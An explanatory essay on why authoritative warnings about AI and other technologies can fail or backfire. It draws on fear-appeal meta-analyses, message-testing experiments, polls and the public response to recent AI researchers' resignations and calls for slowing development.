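# When authoritative warnings about technology backfire: fatigue, polarization and lost credibility

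## What it means for a public warning to backfire

A public warning is a statement that a harm may come, made so that people can act before it does. Weather services warn of storms, and health agencies warn of epidemics. Scientists have also warned about technologies, sometimes ones they had helped to build. These warnings do not always work as intended. People may ignore them, tire of them, split over them along party lines, or stop trusting whoever issued them.

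Artificial intelligence has raised the question again, because since 2023 several of the people who know the technology best have said publicly that it could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). Later that month Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A year later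 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). That same month Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 two leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

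Whether these people are right about AI is a separate question from whether their warnings work, since the public can ignore a true warning and act on a false one. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the Guardian's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, observes that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right".

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent statements about extinction from AI had produced no mass mobilisation. About 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that was holding steady, and very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs, so they have a stake in this reading, and they wrote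 before the events of autumn 2026. Even if they are right, steady concern and few searches would mean that the warnings did little, which is not enough to show that they backfired.

### Backfire and its neighbours

A warning backfires when it leaves the audience less concerned, less willing to act or less trusting than they would have been without it. A drop in concern after a warning doesn't by itself show that the warning backfired. If the share of people concerned about a danger falls from 50% to 45% in the month after a warning, but would have fallen to 40% without one, the warning kept concern 5 percentage points higher.

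Political scientists and psychologists adopted the word "backfire" for cases in which people who receive a correction then hold their mistaken belief more firmly. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* still describes this as a "hypothesized phenomenon". Climate researchers use the word more loosely, for any message that has the opposite effect to the one its sender intended. Both uses require a change in the wrong direction, which distinguishes backfire from three other disappointing outcomes.

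A warning that has no effect is different from one that backfires. The review *Why should I when no one else does?* includes two results from Lee and Liu that show the difference. Lee and Liu told people that only 35% of others did some desirable thing, and compared them with people who received no such message. The two groups did not differ in their intentions to get a flu shot. But when the message was about eating less red meat, those who saw it intended to cut down less than those who didn't, which is backfire. These messages described what other people do and were not warnings, but the test for backfire is the same. A small study may find no difference because it misses a small backfire.

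A short-lived effect can be mistaken for backfire. Concern may jump after a frightening broadcast, then return within a month to where it would have been without the broadcast. Someone who polls only in the second month will call the broadcast useless, and someone who compares the two months may report that concern is collapsing. The broadcast has backfired only if concern ends up lower than it would have been without it.

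A backfire is hardest to recognise when people believe the warning and worry about it, but then do something other than what the warner asked. Such a warning would look successful in a survey that measured only concern. For example, a government that hears that superintelligence could be dangerous may decide that its own country should build it first. Something similar happens inside AI companies, if Coxon is right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarised Coxon's argument as being that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

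A "wrong" response here means one the warner would consider wrong, and warners disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares want development to halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, and asked for a slower pace instead. A reader who finishes Yudkowsky and Soares's book in favour of a slower pace has responded wrongly by their standard, even though Amodei asked for that response.

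### Five things a warning can change

Whether a warning worked also depends on what one measures. There are at least five candidates:

- Belief is how likely or how severe people think the harm is.
- Concern is how much it worries them.
- Salience is how high they rank the issue among all the problems they want dealt with.
- Policy support is whether they favour a particular law or measure.
- Behaviour is what they do: vote, donate, write to a politician, prepare their household.

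A warning's effects can differ from one measure to another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a panel of engineers warns that AI could help attackers shut down a country's electricity grid, and 1,000 adults answer the same questions a week before and a week after the warning. Assume nothing else happened in between, so the warning caused any change in their answers.

| Number of people, out of 1,000, who… | Before | After |
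|---|---|---|
| think such an attack likely within ten years (belief) | 300 | 450 |
| worry about it (concern) | 350 | 500 |
| name it among the three problems they most want solved (salience) | 20 | 20 |
| favour a law that makes grid operators keep manual controls (policy support) | 600 | 600 |
| have written to a politician about it or stored water (behaviour) | 10 | 10 |

The results in the table are consistent with each other. The 150 people who began to worry about the grid still worry more about rent, prices and their parents' health, so it is not among their top three concerns. The law was already popular with people who had never thought about AI but liked the idea of manual controls. The engineers never told anyone what to do. A newspaper would report that the warning was a triumph or that nobody had listened, depending on whether it printed the top two rows or the bottom three.

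Surveys of AI show roughly this pattern. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, although about 60% said they were concerned. The wording of a question can hide this gap between concern and salience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience before the talk whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and 93% agreed. Their agreement doesn't establish salience, because a person can agree that any number of things should be priorities. Measuring salience requires a question that makes people rank problems against each other.

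Backfire can occur in any one of the five without occurring in the others. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* describes a backfire in behaviour. Researchers put health labels on vending machines in a hospital to reduce consumption, but the label with the more credible source increased sales. The increase appeared only in card payments at the emergency department's machine, so it may be due to chance. One explanation the researchers considered is reactance, the urge to do something because someone seems to be restricting it. People who had waited hours for a doctor may have been less willing to take advice.

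### Fatigue, partisan sorting and lost credibility

People who say that the public has "stopped listening" to a warning may have any of three quite different processes in mind.

Warning fatigue is a weaker response to a warning, caused by having received many earlier ones. Showing it would require comparing people who differ only in how many warnings they have heard, and finding that those who have heard more respond less to the next one. If fatigue alone weakened the response, it would not matter who issued the next warning or whether the earlier ones had come true.

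Partisan sorting means that people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. It appears in repeated polls as a widening gap between parties, though the national average may stay the same. The standard examples come from climate change. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes an experiment in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after reading about the possible health effects of climate change. This pattern does not always hold, however. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found some evidence of a drop in left-wing participants' intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways.

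Credibility is how far an audience thinks a source is both competent and honest, and a source can lose it on either count. The Guardian's reviewer questioned Yudkowsky's competence, recalling that he had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Critics question the honesty of companies that warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, and see "hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. If a source had lost credibility, people would respond less to its warnings but would still respond to the same warning from others.

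A single poll cannot show whether a warning backfired through fatigue, partisan sorting or lost credibility. Suppose concern about AI fell from 60% to 50% in a country with two parties of equal size. If it had risen to 80% in one party and dropped to 20% in the other, the cause would be sorting. If it had fallen by ten points in both, and most among people who had heard the most warnings, fatigue would be the better guess. If people had stopped responding to company executives but still responded to university scientists, the executives would have a credibility problem. The remedies also differ, so a campaign that responded to sorting by issuing fewer warnings would be addressing the wrong problem.

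### Why cause is hard to establish

All of this assumes that researchers can tell what effect a warning had, and usually they can't. In an experiment, they give a message to some people at random and withhold it from the rest. But when a famous scientist speaks to a national newspaper, the news reaches everyone who follows such things at about the same time, which seldom leaves an unwarned group for comparison.

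The Harvard study by Kestin and Soares shows what evidence about a warning's effect can leave out. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book, then Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. The audience answered the same survey before and after. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimates, while 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. The warning appears to have worked, but the roughly 180 people who attended had all chosen to be there, and their starting median was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed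 expected. The study also had no comparison group, and because the second survey came straight after the event, it can't show whether the change lasted.

Experiments with a proper comparison group can also be unreliable. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, whose criticisms the climate replication discusses, pointed out that many reports of backfire rest on a single survey question, which measures an attitude poorly, and that participants may guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated one well-known vaccine experiment using several questions for each attitude, a group that saw no correction, and a follow-up survey a week later. The backfire effect did not reappear. This is a good reason to be wary of dramatic claims about backfire, but the result may not apply to warnings, which tell people that a danger is real rather than that a belief is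 false.

Outside the laboratory, warnings also coincide with other events that may affect public opinion. Hinton left Google within weeks of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and soon after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. When Coxon resigned, an AI cyberattack on the company Hugging Face had already unsettled Washington, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that chief executives' calls for a slowdown further increased public attention. A rise in concern at either time could have been due to the warning or to any of these other events. A fall in concern is also hard to explain. If a war or a recession pushes AI off the front pages, later polls will look much as they would if people had grown tired of hearing about it.

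When people act on a warning in time and the harm never comes, the outcome looks just like that of a false alarm. This problem is called the preparedness paradox.

### Four earlier warnings

Much of the evidence has to come from older cases, none of which is a perfect match, because the AI warnings are recent and nobody knows how they will turn out.

With both climate change and AI, scientists warn of harm from something that people use every day and companies profit from, and rival countries would have to agree on a remedy. But thermometers already record the warming, while nobody has a comparable series of measurements for the risk of extinction from AI.

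Pandemics, like AI, move so fast that officials must either warn while the evidence is thin or warn too late. But unlike with AI, people have lived through many outbreaks, so epidemiologists can estimate how often they occur and how many people they kill.

With both nuclear weapons and AI, scientists with inside knowledge of the technology warned about it while rival powers raced to acquire it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the two cases differ because the public had seen the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so the nuclear warning described something close to their own experience.

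The Y2K problem was a fault in older software that stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. As with AI, the public had to take specialists' word for a danger inside computers. But programmers knew when the Y2K danger would come and how to repair the fault. By contrast, Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence behave as intended.

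## Frightening messages and the belief that something can be done

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into taking a recommended action by describing a threat. Psychologists have tested fear appeals in experiments since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, infections and other dangers to a person's own health.

For decades, experiments on frightening messages seemed to contradict each other. The messages persuaded people in many of them, but in others they did nothing or pushed people in the opposite direction. Witte (1992), in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both outcomes.

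### Two ways to stop being afraid

In Witte's account, a person who receives a frightening message first judges the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If they think the harm is trivial or only happens to other people, they have no reason to pay further attention. If they think it is serious and likely to happen to them, they become afraid and want to stop being afraid.

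What people do after a frightening message depends on two beliefs, together called efficacy: that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they are able to take it (self-efficacy). A smoker who is sure that quitting would protect her lungs, but equally sure that she could never quit, has high response efficacy and very low self-efficacy.

Frightened people with enough efficacy try to reduce the danger, while those without it try to reduce their fear instead. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who use their phones. A frightened driver who believes he can leave the phone alone will do so. One who doesn't may persuade himself that he can text safely, which calms him without making him safer. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the same account to environmental risks.

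*Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes two experiments by Brown and colleagues on defensive reactions to frightening messages. In one, smokers read a booklet about the harms of smoking, illustrated with either distressing photographs, such as a gangrenous foot, or milder pictures. Those who saw the distressing photographs rated their own risk of disease lower than the others did. In the other experiment, on alcohol, the defensive reaction was clear only among regular drinkers who had more problems with alcohol and a stronger tendency towards denial. Because both experiments compared one booklet with another, they can't show whether the distressing booklet was worse than no booklet.

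Few people predict such reactions. Ten Hoor and colleagues showed the booklets to 93 students and asked them to guess how the original smokers and drinkers had responded. The students expected the distressing booklets to raise people's sense of risk. The researchers then told them what had happened and explained why. When 71 of the students guessed again a week later, their expectations had barely changed. Campaigners who rely on their own sense of what would scare people into action may be making the same mistake.

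### The average effect of a frightening message

Reviewers convert results to a common scale so they can pool experiments that used different questionnaires. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores are spread. Suppose people who receive no message score an average of 50 out of 100 on their intention to get vaccinated, with a standard deviation of 20. A message with a *d* of 0.29 would raise the average to about 56. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who received the message would score above 50, compared with half of those who didn't.

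*Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), covered 127 papers with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or no message. The reviewers combined the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure for each sample, and found an overall effect of *d* = 0.29.

This effect is real but small. Dolores Albarracín, one of the reviewers, warned in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that fear appeals are no panacea, but also said they more than double the probability of change. The second remark overstates the effect. By the meta-analysis's own conversion formula, a *d* of 0.29 raises the odds of change by about 70%, and the probability by less than that.

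Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages with a statement about efficacy had an average *d* of 0.43, against 0.21 for those without one. Messages that asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, also averaged 0.43, against 0.21 for those that asked for something repeated, such as regular exercise. Effects were slightly larger in samples with more women.

Messages that stressed only how severe the harm was improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed the audience's own susceptibility did change behaviour.

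Highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. The difference was −0.05, but the margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could still have helped or harmed modestly.

### The search for backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the prediction that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement would leave people worse off than the comparison group. They found that such messages still worked, but less well than messages with an efficacy statement. They also sorted the samples by topic, audience, type of recommended behaviour and several other features, and found no category in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

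Only one category of messages in the main comparisons had an average effect below zero. These messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, or fast driving for people who prided themselves on their driving. The average *d* was −0.11 across 18 samples, with a margin of error from −0.41 to 0.18, so the messages may have done slight harm, slight good, or nothing.

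Individual experiments did find negative effects, and some fit Witte's model well. Smalec and Klingle tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. The *d* was 1.40 among those told that this would be easy and −0.60 among those told that it would be difficult. But each figure is based on only 22 people, so the negative one could easily be due to chance. Wong and Cappella found an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy (278 people) and −0.01 with low efficacy (277 people), so the low-efficacy message was ineffective but not harmful. One of Witte's own experiments is hard to reconcile with the model. Witte and Morrison told 122 participants that condoms work and are easy to use, and the participants still moved slightly the wrong way, with a *d* of −0.32.

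These experiments took place under conditions that favour persuasion. The participants were 23 years old on average and were shown a message they might otherwise have skipped. About four-fifths of the samples answered the questions on the same day they saw the message. The 27 samples measured more than two weeks later also showed positive effects on average, which is some evidence that the change can last. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected their results to hold for real campaigns but said this still needed testing.

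### Why a review of six studies reached a darker conclusion

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, told campaigners to use threats only when pilot studies showed that their campaign raised efficacy. They based this on six studies, because they accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behavior. In those studies, threat affected behavior only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy affected it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

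An example with invented scores out of 100 shows what this pattern implies. A higher score means people did more of what the message recommended. The example assumes that the standard deviation is 20 and that efficacy makes no difference when the threat is mild.

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 50 | 50 |
| Strong threat | 42 | 56 |

Among people with high efficacy, the strong threat raises the score by 6 points, a *d* of 0.30. Among people under strong threat, high efficacy raises it by 14 points, a *d* of 0.70. Both are close to what Peters and colleagues found. But the scores can fit both results only if the strong threat lowers the score of people with low efficacy, here by 8 points. Ten Hoor and colleagues, a team that included Peters and Kok, reported a negative effect in this group, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

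One review found no backfire, and the other came close to finding it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether a message contained an efficacy statement. A leaflet about tetanus may contain none, but most of its readers already know that a nurse can give them a vaccine, so their efficacy is high and the fear appeal works on them. Experimenters who set out to vary efficacy sometimes go much further and tell people that the remedy is difficult or unreliable.

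The two reviews also measured different things. Peters and colleagues counted only what people did, which is harder to change than what people say they intend to do. The studies they reviewed were also better designed to show whether the effect of a threat depends on efficacy. In the larger review, messages with and without efficacy statements mostly came from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. But six studies are too few to establish that frightening people who have low efficacy does harm, particularly when the result that would show harm was not statistically significant.

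### The belief that the remedy works

Most of these experiments treated efficacy as one thing. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to separate its two parts in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. They counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. Fear appeals that said the recommended action worked had an average *d* of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that said nothing about it. Telling people they could take the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

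They also examined 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. Adding this information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found with far fewer studies. The evidence that efficacy information helps frightened people to act is therefore much stronger than the evidence that frightening people without it does harm.

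Self-efficacy may still matter. The evidence on it is thin, because only one of the 84 papers varied it separately from response efficacy. A sentence such as "you can do this" may also not convince anyone. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier review by Sheeran and colleagues, which looked at whether people's beliefs had changed. The *d* was 0.38 when a programme had raised only response efficacy and 0.98 when it had also raised self-efficacy. Those figures come from eight and seven studies respectively, not all of which used fear appeals, but they suggest that self-efficacy matters when a campaign manages to change it, for example by teaching a skill.

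This meta-analysis also tests directly for backfire, because some experiments told people outright that the remedy was poor. Frightening messages that cast doubt on whether the action worked still had a positive average effect of 0.23. Those that called the action difficult averaged 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Few experiments had tried either kind of message, and Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that researchers may have written the frightening messages more persuasively in other respects. Even so, discouraging people seems to have weakened the fear appeal without reversing it.

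### From a person's own health to a shared danger

Most of this research concerns dangers that one person can reduce alone. A woman who is frightened of cancer can book a screening, and she benefits even if nobody else does. If climate change frightens her, she can easily take the train instead of flying, but that will make no measurable difference to the temperature. Nobody can honestly tell her that her action will remove the danger, only that she is able to act. If response efficacy matters most, as Bigsby and Albarracín found, fear appeals are difficult to use for shared dangers.

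Their own figures fit this worry. Frightening messages about the environment had an average effect (*d*) of 0.06, the smallest of any topic, compared with 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for a group that included vaccines and other diseases. With an effect of that size, about 52% of the people who received the message would score above the average of those who didn't.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for messages about the environment and society, but they also counted changes in attitudes. Perhaps frightening environmental messages change what people think more than what they plan to do. One review had only 13 samples and the other only 11 comparisons, so the difference could also come from which experiments each happened to include.

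Small effects don't prove that the shared nature of the danger is to blame. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages about dental hygiene had an effect of only 0.10 and messages about driving 0.13, although people can brush their teeth and slow down without anyone's cooperation. Flossing and careful driving have to be repeated, as do most of the things that environmental campaigns ask of households, so repetition could also explain the small effects.

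*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which roughly 370 people read either a more or a less threatening article about Covid-19. The more threatening article made people feel slightly more threatened, but the two groups' intentions to take precautions were practically the same. Because average perceived threat differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment shows little about what real alarm would have done. People living through the pandemic may already have been too afraid for an article to frighten them much more.

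Studies of fear appeals seldom measure whether changed intentions lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and just as many people took the vaccine either way.

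### What efficacy could mean for AI

None of these reviews covers the recent warnings about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues stopped searching for studies in February 2015 and Bigsby and Albarracín in September 2019, before Hinton and the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Applying the reviews' results to AI means assuming that people respond to an unfamiliar, disputed and shared danger somewhat as they do to a familiar disease.

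If the findings on frightening messages apply to AI, many AI warnings leave out the most helpful part, which is what can be done about the danger. The 2023 statement, for example, recommended no particular action, so readers who found it convincing were left afraid and had to work out a remedy alone. The model predicts that some of them will try to reduce their fear rather than the danger, perhaps by deciding that AI is mostly hype or by avoiding the subject. In a poll, they would look like people the warning had never convinced.

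It is harder to convince people that something can be done about AI than about tetanus, because they have to believe several things at once. A voter must think that the proposed measure, such as a halt or a testing law, would reduce the danger, that governments and companies would adopt it and keep to it, and that her letter or vote makes this more likely. Reminding her that a letter takes only ten minutes would not help if she is certain that a worldwide halt would work but sees no chance that the United States and China would ever agree to one.

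People who warn of the same danger can also weaken confidence in each other's remedies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei all say the danger is serious, and Amodei also says the halt the other two ask for can't be carried out. All three may be giving their honest opinion, but a frightened reader who trusts them still receives the kind of message that experimenters write to lower people's belief that something can be done.

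How much a person can do also depends on who they are. A legislator can introduce a bill, and an engineer at an AI company can refuse a project or resign, as Coxon did. Almost everyone else can act only as one of many, so a warning to them would have to explain what large numbers of people could achieve together. The results on one-off behaviours suggest that it should ask for one specific action, such as a letter before a particular vote, rather than lasting vigilance.

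Claims that something can be done about a threat also have to be true. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence can't honestly promise that safety research will succeed, but can argue that slower development would give researchers more time.

The engineers who build AI may be the hardest audience to frighten into acting. Warnings that AI could kill everyone combine a mention of death with a request to stop or slow down work that many of these engineers are proud of. That combination resembles the only category in Tannenbaum and colleagues' main comparisons with an average effect below zero, although the behaviors studied there, such as tanning and driving, are very different from AI research.

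## Concern, priority and action

Experiments on smoking and vaccines are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI, but researchers have begun to test AI messages directly. Since September 2026, a real warning has also reached far more people than any experiment could. The AI experiments and the response to that warning suggest that a warning about AI can persuade people that the danger is real without making it one of their main concerns. It is much harder to find out what people then do.

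### Five headlines about extinction

In 2024 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American, to test whether talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) explains that critics often make this complaint. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

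One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would sound alike.

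People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the comparison group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A difference of 0.25 would result if one person in four gave a rating one point higher and everyone else's stayed the same. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

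These figures come from a question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, which combines two questions in one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. All these questions measure belief more than concern.

The results on immediate harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 on the five-point scale, but the 0.12 rise in the third experiment was not significant after correction. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. They also rated immediate harms as more likely, though this result was weaker still. The third experiment, the largest, found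 neither of these effects. Overall, the experiments did not reliably detect extinction warnings crowding out other worries about AI.

People remained more worried throughout about AI's immediate harms than its existential ones. Even those who had just read five headlines about extinction thought immediate harms more likely.

Each participant saw the headlines only once, so the results may reveal little about the effect of years of news coverage. The participants also answered in 2024, when AI was less capable and fewer insiders had spoken out. The experiments included a petition for responsible AI development, which would have tested action, but the article gives results only for the ratings.

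### Choosing the best and worst message

Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to asking about action. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. This method prevents respondents from rating every message highly.

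Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Jobs may have done well partly because people were already uneasy about them. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

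Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could pull its average down. A message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, meaning people chose its messages as best about as often as worst.

A message can score low in such a test and still work. Suppose that a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to write to their representative, and one about extinction would persuade 8. If people judged the messages accurately, they would choose the extinction message as the worse of the two, although it works. The ranking would be the same if the jobs message instead stopped 2 people in 100 from writing and the extinction message stopped 6. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a group that saw no message. This survey had no such group, so it does not show that the extinction messages had no effect or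 that they backfired.

The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. People may be no better at this than the students who wrongly guessed how smokers would react to distressing photographs.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches who is most likely to respond to messages about AI risk and take action. The paper recommends that campaigners lead with jobs and children, and the message test supports that advice. But Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. So although they have a strategy to defend, they have no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly.

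Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Like a campaign about extinction, one about jobs could therefore worry many people but lead few of them to write letters.

Search data provide better evidence for concrete messages. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit on AI safety that followed it. They rose in August 2025, when news coverage linked a 16-year-old's suicide to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting mobilisation.

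### An hour of argument

The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed heard a long case for extinction risk from one of its best-known advocates. It seems to have affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by about 12 percentage points. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but that is too few people to show much.

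The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. This result seems more favorable to extinction warnings than the message test, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. Respondents in the message test compared a short message with others, whereas the 89 people in this study had chosen to attend and were given a talk, a debate and time for questions. Neither study measured whether people took any action. Many people also agree with the priority statement without hearing a lecture, including 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite.

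### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after only four months there. His warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives drew 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios. One person can account for several views, and many viewers may have scrolled past in a second or two, but earlier resignations had drawn far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two of them. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which said "the world is in peril", had about 1 million in two days.

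Several people who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

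Coxon's argument was not new, so most explanations for the response concern its timing. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, data centers weren't a political issue. Several pollsters and trackers found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. So Coxon was addressing people who already had a grievance against the industry.

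This can't be the whole explanation. In July 2026, well after opinion had turned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who were all far more senior than Coxon. The political reaction was still much weaker.

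Lichtenberg's other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep coming across it, so they repeat it and expose more people to it. Something close to chance can start a cascade, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. But this explanation would have fitted equally well if Sharma's post had spread widely in February and Coxon's had not.

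### Opinion polls two weeks later

Two large American polls began just over two weeks after the resignation. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

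The other poll came from AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

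These figures are high, but a single poll can't show a rise, so they don't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind. One question can be compared with March. In September, 53% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the March figure. This is only weak evidence that Coxon had no effect, because people can come to fear extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

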